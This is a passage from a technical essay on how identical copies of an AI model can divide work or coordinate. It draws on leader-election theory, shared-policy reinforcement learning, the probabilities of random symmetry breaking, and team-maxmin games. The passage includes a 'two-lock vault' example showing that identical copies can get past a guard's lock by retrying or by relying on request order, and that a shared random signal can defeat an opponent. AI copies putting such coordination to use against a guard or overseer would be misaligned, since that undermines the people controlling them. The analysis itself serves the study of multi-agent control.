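| A separate network for each agent | −401 | −398 |
| One network for each group of similar agents | −372 | −374 |

Numbering the agents helped a great deal but did not close the gap. In a related test, giving the labelled network more parameters as the number of colours grew did not solve the problem either. Christianos and colleagues suggest that what the network learns for one agent interferes with what it has learned for another. But in a simulated warehouse with 16 robots and rare rewards, separate networks did worse, scoring 0.33 on average, against 21.30 for one network with numbered robots and 32.27 for one network per group. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the results are only weak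 evidence about language models, which can already follow an instruction that assigns jobs to numbers.

Christianos and colleagues proposed grouping agents, as in the last row of the table. In Strategy Logic, this corresponds to one variable for each group. Other researchers have kept a single network and looked for ways to manage without fixed labels, starting from a much older impossibility result.

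### Symmetry that a deterministic policy cannot break

Let ρ be an exchange of the copies in which copy ρ(i) takes the place of copy i. Write S(q) for the state that results from applying the exchange to the state q, and ρa for the joint action in which copy ρ(i) does what copy i does in a. The action of the outsiders is b, as before. The situation is symmetric under the exchange if the following hold for all i, q, a and b:

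- S(q₀) = q₀, so the exchange does not change the starting state;
- c_{ρ(i)}(S(q)) = cᵢ(q), so copy ρ(i) sees after the exchange what copy i saw before it;
- δ(S(q), ρa, b) = S(δ(q, a, b)), so the rules of the game treat the copies alike.

If all copies follow the same deterministic policy π, every state qₜ of the resulting run satisfies S(qₜ) = qₜ, and copies i and ρ(i) have the same context and take the same action at each step.

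The proof is by induction. The claim S(q₀) = q₀ is the first condition. Now suppose that S(qₜ) = qₜ. By the second condition, c_{ρ(i)}(qₜ) = c_{ρ(i)}(S(qₜ)) = cᵢ(qₜ), so copies i and ρ(i) have the same context and π gives them the same action. The joint action a therefore satisfies ρa = a. By the third condition,

S(qₜ₊₁) = S(δ(qₜ, a, b)) = δ(S(qₜ), ρa, b) = δ(qₜ, a, b) = qₜ₊₁

which completes the induction. The copies' contexts are part of the state, so the result holds however much the copies remember, and extra time does not help them.

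An outsider can break the symmetry, for example by sending a message to copy 1 only. But a coalition has the ability to achieve a result only if it succeeds against every reply from the outsiders. If the outsiders always have a reply that treats the copies alike, they can preserve the symmetry, and the copies cannot guarantee any result that requires breaking it.

The result goes back to Dana Angluin's 1980 study of anonymous networks, in which the processors have no names and all run the same program. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) summarises her result as showing that no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader in such a network. The usual example is a ring, for which the textbook chapter *Leader Election* gives a short induction. All processors start in the same state. In each round they all send and receive the same messages and do the same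 computation, so they end in the same state. If one declares itself leader, they all do, even if they know how many processors there are.

Angluin's proof used coverings, a notion from topology, to identify networks where an election is impossible. According to *symmetry breaking in anonymous networks characterizations*, her model was unusual, but the proof works for all reasonable models of parallel computation. Later researchers worked out exactly which networks allow a deterministic election. A star-shaped network does, because the processor at the centre has more connections than the others. A more surprising case is a network of two groups, of m and n processors, where each processor is connected to every processor in the other group. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* cites a proof that an election is possible there if and only if m and n have no common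 factor greater than 1.

The same obstacle appears in current machine learning. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained teams on the splitting task, which they call the XOR game. Six existing methods with a shared policy all scored zero when every agent took its most probable action. Patil and colleagues instead gave the agents random numbers, which act as temporary labels. In a different game, in which agents collect food that reappears at random places, their system did about as well without this mechanism. They explain that the agents already see different surroundings there, so their observations serve as labels.

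### Why the names of actions matter

Two copies that choose the same action can do different things. Imagine two robots that face each other across a corridor with a door at its west end and another at its east end. Robot 1 faces north, with the west door on its left, and Robot 2 faces south, with the east door on its left. They go to different doors whether both turn left or both turn right, so they can split up without labels but can never meet at one door. If their actions were "go west" and "go east" instead, they could meet but never split up.

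The induction applies in both cases, but the exchange is different. When actions refer to left and right, exchanging the robots also exchanges the doors. This turns a state with both robots at the west door into one with both at the east door, so the original state is not symmetric and the robots cannot reach it.

Relative actions also solve the three-job task. If the three copies sit around a table with one job sheet between each pair of neighbours, the policy "take the job on your left" gives each copy a different job, even though all three have the same context and choose the same action.

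In software, the same action often has different effects when different copies take it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Each copy worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, and kept the code in a folder called /workspace. The same command to edit a file in /workspace therefore changed a different file in each container. So the actions in a game structure should be the model's outputs, such as the text of a command. An analyst who names actions by their effects will wrongly conclude that copies with the same context must have the same effect.

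Relative actions can also create labels. Suppose three copies, A, B and C, have identical prompts, and each has the other two as its "first contact" and "second contact". A's first contact is B, B's is C, and C's is B. If every copy sends a message to its first contact, A receives no messages, C receives one and B receives two. Their contexts now differ, so the policy can assign a job to each message count. But if C's first contact is A, the contacts form a circle, each copy receives one message, and the copies stay alike forever.

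A map of the network does not help in the circular case, because a copy still cannot tell where it is on the map. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007) reports a general theorem by Yamashita and Kameda that in a network with enough symmetry, measured by a quantity called symmetricity, no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader for every way of numbering each processor's connections, even if all processors know the layout.

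### Arrival order and memory

Copies that start at different times do not automatically have different contexts. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (Miller, 2020) considers identical radio nodes that differ only in when they wake up. Each node's clock starts when it wakes, so no node can read its wake-up time from its own clock. Timing can affect a node only through what it hears, or does not hear, from other nodes at a particular point in its program. For each pattern of wake-up times that allows an election, Miller gives an algorithm that elects a leader in time O(n²σ), where n is the number of nodes and σ is the gap between the earliest and latest wake-up.

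In *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity?*, Blanchard and Guerraoui study processes that start in the same state and need distinct names. Researchers have known since Angluin's work that getting distinct names takes a "grain of salt", such as an asymmetric network or random bits. Blanchard and Guerraoui show that timing can provide it under weaker assumptions.

Copies with identical prompts can still open the two-lock vault if the order in which their requests arrive gives them different observations. Suppose each copy requests one lock per call, a lock accepts only the first request to reach it, and both locks are released when the call ends. The shared policy is "request the left lock until a request is refused, then request the right lock". In the first call, both copies request the left lock and one is refused. In the second call, the refused copy requests the right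 lock while the other requests the left one again, and the vault opens. The induction does not apply because the left lock accepts one copy's request and refuses the other's. If it refused both requests whenever they competed, the copies would make the same choices forever.

Carlini's team used a similar mechanism. A copy claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared code repository. If two copies tried to claim the same task, the version-control software accepted one claim and made the other copy choose a different task. Carlini also gave some copies different prompts, for example asking one to remove duplicate code and another to write documentation.

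When the copies needed the compiler they were writing to compile the Linux kernel, claiming separate tasks no longer helped, because the kernel was in effect one large task. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the copies' compiler for the rest. Different copies then saw failures in different files and could work on different bugs.

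Agents that act one after another can also use their position in the order as a label. Patil and colleagues tested a system in which each agent sees the choices of those before it, and it solved the splitting task every time. But when they trained it with two agents and three options and then tested it with three agents and three options, it scored zero if every agent took its most probable action. They add that someone outside the team has to fix the order, because agreeing on who goes first is itself a symmetry-breaking problem.

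Differences that arise during a run are useful later only if the copies remember them. *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks* (Dereniowski and Pelc, 2012) studies identical agents that move through a network of unlabelled nodes. The agents can elect a leader only by using asymmetries in their starting positions, which they must discover by exploring the network and meeting one another.

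*Symmetric Synthesis* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2017) gives an exact account of how memory preserves such differences. It covers a ring of n processes running the same program, where each process sees all n inputs in order, starting from its own position. A behaviour of the ring is possible only if every rotation that leaves the input history unchanged also leaves the outputs unchanged. For example, if the inputs around a ring of four processes are always 1, 0, 1, 0, rotating them by two places changes nothing, so the ring can have two leaders on opposite sides but not a single leader.

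The number of rotations that leave a whole sequence of inputs unchanged is the greatest common divisor of the numbers for each step, so it can fall over time but never rise. If four processes receive the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 in the first step and 0, 0, 0, 0 in every later step, the numbers for those steps are 2 and 4, which gives 2 for the whole sequence. Processes that remember the first step can therefore keep acting as two different pairs, while processes without memory can respond only to the current input, so all four must act alike from the second step on.

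Clearing a copy's transcript between calls has the same effect. If three copies learn their numbers only in the first call, they can take three different jobs in that call but must all take the same job in the next. In a free coalition, one member can always search, another always draft and the third always check, without remembering anything. Erasing memory can therefore restore a difference between the two kinds of team that the labels had removed. If the operator repeats the number in every prompt, the copies keep their labels but still lose any other differences they picked up in earlier calls.

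Shared notes alone do not bring those differences back. Carlini's copies started each session in a fresh container with no earlier context, and he told them to keep progress files for later sessions. Such files preserve what the team knows, but copies that read the same file all get the same information from it. In the vault example, suppose the operator clears both transcripts after every call but shows both copies a log with the entry "one request for the left lock was refused". Neither copy can tell whether the request was its own, so both will ask for the same lock again. If the log names the refused copy and each prompt contains the copy's own name, the vault opens on the second call.

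## How far private randomness lets identical copies divide work

Two copies with identical contexts can still act differently if the software samples each copy's output independently. This private randomness can make the copies likely to divide the work, but it cannot guarantee that they will. The likelihood depends on the task, the size of the team and whether the copies can try again.

The probabilities below assume that the copies' draws are independent. Software usually computes draws from a starting number, the seed, so two copies that start from the same seed make the same draws and do the same work. Linked draws can also help. If someone shuffles two cards marked "left" and "right" and deals one to each copy, the copies split every time. Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, describe a communication channel that likewise breaks the symmetry in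 a single use, although it carries no information. Dealing the cards amounts to assigning labels at random, so the probabilities below exclude such linked draws.

### The best odds in a single round

When the copies have equal contexts, a shared policy for one round is a list of probabilities, one for each option, that every copy draws from. At the two doors, if each copy chooses "left" with probability p, the copies split with probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, whereas a free coalition splits with probability 1.

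The free coalition gains nothing from randomness here. Its chance of success is an average over deterministic joint plans, so at least one of those plans does as well as the average or better. This argument fails for copies because the best of those plans may assign them different actions.

Many tasks fix how many copies should choose each option but not which ones. Suppose exactly N₁ copies must choose option 1, N₂ option 2, and so on up to option L, with n copies in all. If the policy chooses option l with probability pₗ, the team succeeds with probability

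n! / (N₁! ⋯ N_L!) · p₁^N₁ ⋯ p_L^N_L

This is largest when pₗ = Nₗ/n for every l, so the copies should draw each option in the proportion the task requires. If exactly one copy must act while the others wait, each should act with probability 1/n, and the team succeeds with probability

n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

As n grows, this probability falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, so even a very large team can produce a single leader in one round more than a third of the time.

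If n copies must choose n different options out of K, the best policy gives every option the same probability. To see why, take two options with probabilities a and b. The team's chance of success has the form X·ab + Y·(a + b) + Z, where X, Y and Z are not negative and do not depend on a or b. Replacing a and b by their average leaves a + b alone and never lowers ab, so evening out the probabilities can only help. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same result from Maclaurin's inequality. With equal probabilities, the second copy avoids the first copy's option with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier options with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on, which gives

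∏ (1 − i/K), for i from 1 to n − 1

The table gives the best chance of success in one round for copies with equal contexts. A free coalition would score 1 everywhere.

| Task | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one copy acts | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.387 |
| n different options out of n | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.00036 |
| n different options out of 100 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.628 |

Copies that choose at random are much more likely to make different choices when there are spare options. Ten copies choosing among ten jobs almost never all pick different ones, but ten copies choosing among 100 unused file names do so more often than not.

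Sometimes the copies should not try to divide the work. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* gives an example with ten robots and three actions. The robots receive a reward of 1 if they all play a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b while the rest play c, and nothing otherwise. Under a shared policy, the second plan succeeds at most 38.7% of the time, so its reward would have to exceed about 2.58 to make it the better choice. The robots should therefore all play a, which gives them almost as much reward as they could get with separate policies.

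### When the loss grows exponentially

When n copies must each take a different one of n jobs, their best chance of success is n!/nⁿ, or roughly √(2πn)·e⁻ⁿ for large n. This chance falls roughly exponentially as the team grows, even though it doesn't matter which copy takes which job. A free coalition, whose members can follow different policies, can always succeed by assigning the jobs in advance.

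Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exponential gap for a different game. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1 once. The reward is 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and every other joint action earns nothing. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If a shared policy chooses 0 with probability θ, each of the two paying joint actions has probability θ^(n/2)·(1 − θ)^(n/2), so the expected reward is

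2 · [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2)

The product θ(1 − θ) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at θ = 1/2, so the best shared policy earns 2 · (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ. For ten agents, this is about one five-hundredth of what separate policies earn.

This reward rule is much stricter than requiring an even split. With ten agents, 252 of the 1,024 joint actions put five agents on each side, but only two of them are rewarded. If all 252 were rewarded, copies tossing fair coins would have an expected reward of 0.246. For large n, it would be about √(2/(πn)), which falls slowly. The exponential loss in this game comes from requiring particular agents to take particular sides without telling them which agents they are. Giving each agent its own number in its input would eliminate that loss.

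*Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which this is easy to overlook. Two groups of N agents earn a reward only if every agent chooses the action with its own number within the group. A shared policy succeeds with probability at most (1/N)^(2N). The paper then gives each group its own list of actions, with a mask that hides the other group's list, and concludes that a shared policy can now earn the full reward. But the mask is the same for everyone in a group. If the members of a group have equal observations, they still draw from the same distribution, and the probability that they all choose their own numbers is at most (1/N)^N. For both groups together, the maximum is again (1/N)^(2N), so the masks don't raise it unless something else distinguishes the members of each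 group.

### Trying again

Copies do much better if they learn after each round whether they have split. Suppose their shared policy is to choose doors by coin toss until they split, then stay where they are. The probability that they have not split after t rounds is 2^(−t), which is below one in a million after 20 rounds. On average, they need two rounds to split.

Under any shared policy, two copies choosing between two doors fail to split for t rounds with probability at least 2^(−t). Until they split, both receive the same feedback, "not split yet". Each copy's first t choices under that feedback form a sequence of doors, and the two copies draw their sequences independently from the same distribution. They fail in all t rounds exactly when their sequences match. Since there are 2^t possible sequences, two independent draws from the same distribution match with probability at least 2^(−t).

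The copies succeed in this game almost surely, that is, with probability 1, but success is not certain because they could toss matching coins forever. That run has probability 0 but is still a possible path, and ATL requires success on every path. A game structure can model chance as a player outside the team that chooses how the coins land. This player can always give both copies the same result, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F split is false. A probabilistic logic can express that the copies can eventually split with probability 1, and within t rounds with probability 1 − 2^(−t).

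The difference matters to someone guarding the two-lock vault. If the copies have identical prompts and independent draws, and can keep trying the locks, they will almost surely open the vault, even though they are classed under ATL as unable to. Limiting the number of attempts would offer some protection, since with three attempts they would still fail one time in eight.

Larger teams also gain from feedback if they use it well. If ten copies all draw new jobs whenever any two clash, they need about 2,756 rounds on average to cover ten jobs. They do better if each copy keeps a job once it has that job to itself, and draws again otherwise. Researchers who study players competing for slot machines call this rule musical chairs. With k copies still searching, each has a probability of (k/10)·(9/10)^(k−1) per round of finding a free job that no other copy has picked. Adding up the waiting times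 gives fewer than 40 rounds on average.

Under this rule, the last copy wastes most of its draws on jobs that other copies already hold. Zhang and colleagues propose a version in which a copy also avoids the jobs on which it recently failed. With three copies, three jobs and reliable feedback, this change makes the logarithm of the failure probability fall more than twice as fast per round.

### Staying apart takes memory

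Copies that can separate once may not be able to stay apart. If the operator clears both transcripts after every round and repeats the same prompt, neither copy knows which door it chose last time. Each draws again from the same context, so they choose different doors with probability at most 1/2 in each round. They stay apart for t rounds with probability at most 2^(−t) and forever with probability 0. They can still achieve F split with probability 1, because repeated attempts eventually produce a split, but they cannot maintain the split as a free coalition can.

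Each copy needs very little memory, just one bit to record its door when there are two, or enough to name one job among ten. The surroundings can also store this information. If each copy can see which room it is in and whether the other copy is there, the memoryless policy "stay if you are alone, otherwise toss a coin" keeps them apart. For a language model, the result of the draw has to end up in the transcript, a file or some other part of the next context. If the software discards the text in which a copy chose its door, the difference between the copies is lost.

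### Random names

Copies that can exchange messages need only one round of them. Each copy draws a random name from a list of K, sends it to all the others and takes the job that corresponds to its rank among the names. This fails only if two names coincide, which has probability

1 − ∏ (1 − i/K) ≤ n(n − 1)/(2K), with i from 1 to n − 1 in the product

For ten copies with random strings of 32 bits, the bound is 45/2³², or about one in 95 million.

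Random names help identical copies divide work only if the copies exchange them. A copy that draws a long random name but receives nothing from the others still chooses its job independently from the same distribution as they do, so n copies can cover n jobs with probability at most n!/nⁿ. Exchanging names helps because each copy's context then shows which name is its own and which belong to the others.

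The policy also has to spread its choices across a long list of names. If it gives one name a probability of 0.3, any two copies will clash at least 9% of the time, however many other names are available.

Patil and colleagues prove a theorem that links the splitting task for n players to random names. When each player generates and shares k random bits, they give the chance of success as the chance that all the strings differ:

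C(2^k, n) · n! / 2^(nk)

where C(2^k, n) is the number of ways to choose n strings out of 2^k. This is the product formula again, with K = 2^k. It assumes that the players make no further random draws. Two copies that share one bit each will have different bits half the time, as the formula gives, but after a tie they can still toss coins to choose their doors, which raises their chance of splitting to 3/4.

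Copies can elect a leader even if each can send messages only to its neighbour. Itai and Rodeh designed a randomised election for a ring of anonymous processors, where no deterministic election is possible. Each processor is given the size of the ring, n. Every processor still in the running draws a random number and sends it round the ring with a counter of the steps travelled, so a processor can recognise its own message when the count reaches n. A processor that alone has the largest number becomes the leader. If several share the largest number, they draw again and the rest drop out. The election ends with probability 1, but ties could continue for any number of rounds. Without n, a processor could mistake another's message for its own if both had drawn the same number.

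### When feedback is unreliable

So far the copies have always known whether they clashed. Zhang and colleagues ask how fast the chance of failure can fall when users may be wrong about whether they clashed, and one application they mention is copies of one AI model given the same prompt. In their main example, n users repeatedly choose among several arms, as on a row of slot machines. A user who is alone on an arm receives a reward with probability μ, and users who share an arm each receive one with probability ε. At the end, every user must choose a number from 1 to n, and the protocol succeeds if all the numbers differ.

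If μ = ε on every arm, users cannot detect clashes. Their observations are then independent, so no protocol of any length can bring the chance of failure below 1 − n!/nⁿ. If there are at least two arms and μ differs from ε on at least one, the chance of failure can fall exponentially with the number of rounds.

In general, each round can reduce the chance of failure by at most a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues prove this by comparing the real system with an imaginary one in which the users' observations are independent, or become independent once some hidden variable is fixed. In the imaginary system, users who all follow the same policy must often choose the same number, and Zhang and colleagues bound how much less often this can happen in the real one. Their bound covers every protocol in which the users follow the same policy, including protocols that adapt to feedback. A random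 draw that all users observe would not help.

For two users, they find the exact rate in two simple cases. In one, a user always receives a reward when alone on an arm and never when sharing one, so the chance of failure halves each round, as at the two doors. In the other, the first arm rewards a user with probability μ, but only if the user is alone on it, and the second arm never gives a reward. If each user tries the first arm with probability 1/2, exactly one of them tries it in half the rounds and then receives a reward with probability μ. A rewarded user knows it was alone, so it can take number 1 and leave number 2 to the other. The chance of failure is multiplied by 1 − μ/2 each round, and no protocol achieves a better long-run rate. With μ = 1, this factor is again 1/2. With μ = 0.5, it is 3/4, and the copies need about 48 rounds instead of 20 to reduce the chance of failure to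 one in a million.

Memory matters more when no single observation is conclusive, as when users who share an arm are sometimes still rewarded. Zhang and colleagues prove that if users have a fixed, finite memory and no clock, their chance of failure never falls below some positive constant. The users have some chance of all reaching one particular memory state at the same time. From then on, misleading feedback can always bring them back to that state together, after which they may make the same choices until the end. Adding a clock removes this lower bound. If all the arms have the same two reward probabilities and μ is larger than ε, 4n memory states are then enough for the chance of failure to approach zero, though more slowly than exponentially. A copy with a growing transcript has both a clock and a growing memory, so the lower bound applies only to copies with limited context, and a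 large context window may make it too small to notice.

### Training agents to use random numbers

These probabilities are the best that any shared policy could achieve, and training may produce something worse. In the simplest case, the XOR game, the trained policies reached these limits. The six methods scored zero when every agent took its most probable action, as in deterministic decoding. When Patil and colleagues instead drew actions at random from the same trained policies, the methods scored 0.5 with two agents and two options (the limit is 1/2) and 0.22 with three of each (the limit is 3!/3³).

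To get beyond these limits, Patil and colleagues had every agent draw a number between 0 and 1 at each step and broadcast it to the team. The numbers rank the agents, and in the part of the network that processes information about teammates, each agent ignores those with lower numbers. The highest-ranked agent therefore ignores everyone else, while the lowest-ranked takes all of them into account. The team scored 1.0 in both versions of the game, whether the agents took their most probable actions or drew them at random. When the researchers replaced the ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the team scored no better than with the six methods, so random noise inside each agent is apparently not enough if the agents cannot compare it.

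The ranking did not carry over to a larger team in the XOR game. When Patil and colleagues trained the policy with two agents and three options and then tested it with three agents, it scored 0 under both ways of choosing actions, which is worse than random guessing. Two agents can always succeed without using the third option, so training may never have produced a rule for a third rank. With five agents and five options, training did not converge. Random play earns a reward there only 3.8% of the time, so the agents had few successes to learn from.

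Results were better in other games, where the agents received more informative rewards. Patil and colleagues trained four agents to spread out over a set of landmarks, and the same policy worked for teams of two to eight. In a combat game based on StarCraft, the policy won 49.7% of battles in a larger scenario not used in training, while versions without the ranking won none. In the original scenario, however, the ranking reduced the win rate from 100% to 83.2%.

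### Why improving one copy does not help

A shared policy is a local optimum if no small change made to all the copies together would raise the team's payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* proves that such a policy is also a Nash equilibrium, which means that no single copy can raise the payoff by changing its own strategy, however large the change. If copies succeed only half the time under a locally optimal policy, a developer therefore cannot improve the result by retraining just one of them.

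To prove this, suppose the shared policy is a local optimum but one copy could raise the payoff by switching to some action a. If all the copies shift a small probability δ towards a, the chance that this changes exactly one copy's action is proportional to δ, while the chance that it changes two or more is at most proportional to δ². For small enough δ, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes, so the shared shift raises the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is a local optimum.

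The paper illustrates this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. Let the taxis choose work with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y. The expected payoff is

1.5 − 2xy

The best shared policy is for each taxi to flip its own fair coin (x = y = 0), which gives a payoff of 1.5. If only one taxi changes its policy, the payoff stays at 1.5 because either x or y is still zero. If both change, the payoff falls when they lean the same way and rises when they lean in opposite directions, reaching 2 when one always goes home and the other always goes to work.

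No change by one taxi alone can therefore improve on the coin-tossing optimum, but different changes by both can. The paper proves that, except in certain degenerate games, deterministic local optima among shared policies remain local optima when copies may use different policies, while randomised ones do not. In experiments with randomly generated games for two to five players, the best shared policy that the researchers found was randomised in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions. In games that pay most when everyone chooses the same action, the best shared policy found was always deterministic.

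This kind of instability is partly an opportunity for an operator, because once one taxi leans towards home, for whatever reason, the other does strictly better by always going to work. But if two developers adjust their taxis separately and happen to lean them the same way, the team does worse.

### Large teams

In some tasks, the loss from sharing a policy approaches zero as the team grows. Suppose an operator wants half of n copies to use each of two servers, and the cost is the squared difference between the actual fraction on one server and one half. A free coalition, whose members can follow different policies, can reduce the cost to zero when n is even. Copies that share a policy and each toss a fair coin to choose a server have an expected cost of 1/(4n).

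Whether adding copies helps depends on whether the payoff changes smoothly with the fractions of copies that choose each option. When copies toss coins to choose between two servers, the fraction on each server is within one percentage point of one half about 24% of the time with 100 copies and about 95% of the time with 10,000. But the chance of an exact half falls from 8% to 0.8%, so adding copies does not help if the task requires an exact split. It also does not help copies choose a single leader, because going from no leader to one changes the fraction of leaders by only 1/n but changes the payoff completely. Nor does it help when n copies choose among n jobs and the payoff is the share of jobs covered. The best shared policy covers 65% of the jobs on average with ten copies, and this share falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows.

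Control theorists have proved general results about teams with infinitely many members. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, study static teams, in which no member's action affects what another observes. They show that, under certain uniform integrability and uniform convergence conditions, the optimal policies of finite teams approach an optimal policy for an infinite team, and that identical policies are optimal for the infinite team. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel later proved that identical policies with independent randomness are optimal for infinite exchangeable teams, whose members can trade places without changing the problem. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) cites that result in studying teams whose members also share information about the state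 of the team as a whole.

Both of Sanjari's results concern infinite teams, so they do not by themselves show how much ten copies lose. They suggest, roughly, that an operator who spreads thousands of copies over a few servers can mostly rely on private randomness, while one who needs ten copies to fix ten different bugs should number them or let them see one another's choices.

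## Common random signals and opponents who are also copies

Copies that draw their random numbers separately are hard to predict, but they often fail to coordinate. If they all see the same random draw, called a common random signal, they can act together and still surprise an opponent. An analyst who leaves out this signal will underestimate the copies. The same can happen if the analyst overlooks that the opponents are also copies, because opponents with a shared policy have fewer possible replies.

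### A coin game

Two copies and an opponent each choose heads or tails at the same time. The copies win if they match each other and differ from the opponent. As in ATL, only the worst case counts, so we assume the opponent knows the copies' policy and everything else except the outcomes of their random draws.

Deterministic strategies guarantee nothing. If both copies choose heads, so does the opponent, and if they choose differently, they have already lost.

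Now let the copies draw independently, with copy 1 choosing heads with probability x and copy 2 with probability y. They win with probability xy if the opponent chooses tails and (1 − x)(1 − y) if it chooses heads. The product of these two numbers is

x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) ≤ 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16

so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Two fair coins reach this limit.

Finally, suppose both copies see the same fair coin toss, hidden from the opponent, and choose the side it shows. They always match, and whatever the opponent does, they differ from it half the time, so they win with probability 1/2. No plan guarantees more, because an opponent that chooses by tossing its own fair coin will agree with any matching pair half the time.

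Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, proves the values 1/4 and 1/2 for a version in which the team wins if all three coins match. Swapping the names of the opponent's two choices turns that version into this one. The value is 1/2 when the opponent must fix its probabilities before the team replies. Without a signal, the copies can therefore guarantee 1/4 but no more, while the opponent can hold them to 1/2 but no lower. With a hidden signal, both values are 1/2.

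The gain disappears if the opponent also sees the signal. Given the signal's value, the copies' remaining draws are independent, so the opponent can hold them to 1/4 for each value. Farina suggests that teammates who cannot talk might feed the time on a common clock into a random number generator. This is safe only if the opponent cannot do the same calculation, but an opponent who runs the same model and reads the same clock might be able to.

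Two copies with identical contexts and the same secret seed need no other signal. The shared seed makes their choices match, so they win half the time here, although it also stops them from dividing work in other tasks.

### Team-maxmin values

Game theorists have studied the general problem since von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, considered a team whose members all receive the same payoff and face a single adversary. Let u be the team's expected payoff, s₁ to s_k the members' separate probability distributions over actions, p a distribution over their joint actions, and b the adversary's action. The best guarantees without and with correlation are

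v_No = max over s₁, …, s_k of min over b of u(s₁, …, s_k, b)

v_Cor = max over p of min over b of u(p, b)

A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the team receives v_No. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the proof that one exists to certain games with infinitely many strategies. According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), it is the best Nash equilibrium for the team and is unique except in degenerate games. Other Nash equilibria can be much worse for the team. In the coin game, if all three players choose heads, the copies are certain to lose, but neither copy can do better by switching alone.

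Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, add a third value, v_Com, for teams that can also communicate during play, and show that

v_Com ≥ v_Cor ≥ v_No

One of their examples adds a "spy", a teammate who sees the opponent's move but takes no action. Suppose a third copy watches the opponent in the coin game. The other two always win if it can tell them what it saw before they choose. Otherwise, the team still gets 1/2 with a common signal and 1/4 without one.

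For a game with n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, Basilico and colleagues prove that correlation multiplies the team's guarantee by at most m^(n−2), provided no payoff is negative. Their proof builds separate strategies from the best correlated plan, p. The first member chooses each action with the same probability as under p, and the others choose uniformly among the actions they use under p. A joint action a then has probability at least p(a)/m^(n−2), because the first member contributes a factor of at least p(a) and each of the other n − 2 members contributes a factor of at least 1/m.

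The bound is tight. If the team wins only when everyone, including the adversary, picks the same one of m actions, then v_Cor is 1/m and v_No is 1/m^(n−1). The coin game is the smallest case, where v_Cor is twice v_No. With ten copies instead of two, independent draws would win with probability 1/1,024, and a common signal would still win with probability 1/2.

Such losses may be unusual. Basilico and colleagues also generated games with random payoffs. With three players, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and even with five players it stayed close to 1. But random payoffs probably seldom require an exact match, as a lock with several keys would. In a more structured class of games, about price competition between firms, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions increased.

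For games with several moves, Celli and Gatti express the worst case in terms of |L|, the number of ways the game can end. Correlation can multiply the team's guaranteed payoff by |L|/4. In other games, communication during play can multiply what correlation alone guarantees by √|L|. In random games, however, they found that teams lost very little without a communication device.

These bounds concern free coalitions. Copies with equal contexts can lose more, because they cannot use the strategies in the proof, which give the first member different probabilities from the rest. Choosing uniformly still guarantees them at least v_Cor/m^(n−1), but in some games they can guarantee no more than that. For example, suppose copy 1 must go left and copy 2 right, and the adversary's action makes no difference. A free coalition can always succeed, while copies with equal contexts succeed at most 1/4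 of the time. This is a ratio of 4, compared with the bound of 2 for free coalitions.

### What the signal adds and what it does not

The gain in the coin game comes from the signal, and sharing a policy adds nothing. A free coalition with the same signal does at least as well as the copies, because its members can all adopt the copies' rule for each value of the signal. The table gives the best guaranteed probability of success in the coin game and the splitting task for two agents who make independent private draws, assuming the copies have equal contexts.

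| Team | Coin game | Splitting task |
|---|---|---|
| Free coalition, no signal | 1/4 | 1 |
| Free coalition, common signal | 1/2 | 1 |
| Copies, no signal | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Copies, common signal | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An analyst who compares copies that have a signal with a free coalition that lacks one will find the copies stronger in the coin game, and might mistake this for an advantage of sharing a policy. The analyst can avoid this by including the signal in the game structure, as a toss by a chance player that appears in both copies' contexts but not in the opponent's. The effect of the signal shows up only in a probabilistic logic, because in plain ATL the chance player can always make the coin show the side the opponent picks.

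A common signal alone does not help the copies split. Whatever its value, their contexts are still equal, so they never split without private draws. Even with private draws, the one-round limit of 1/2 applies for every value of the signal and therefore on average.

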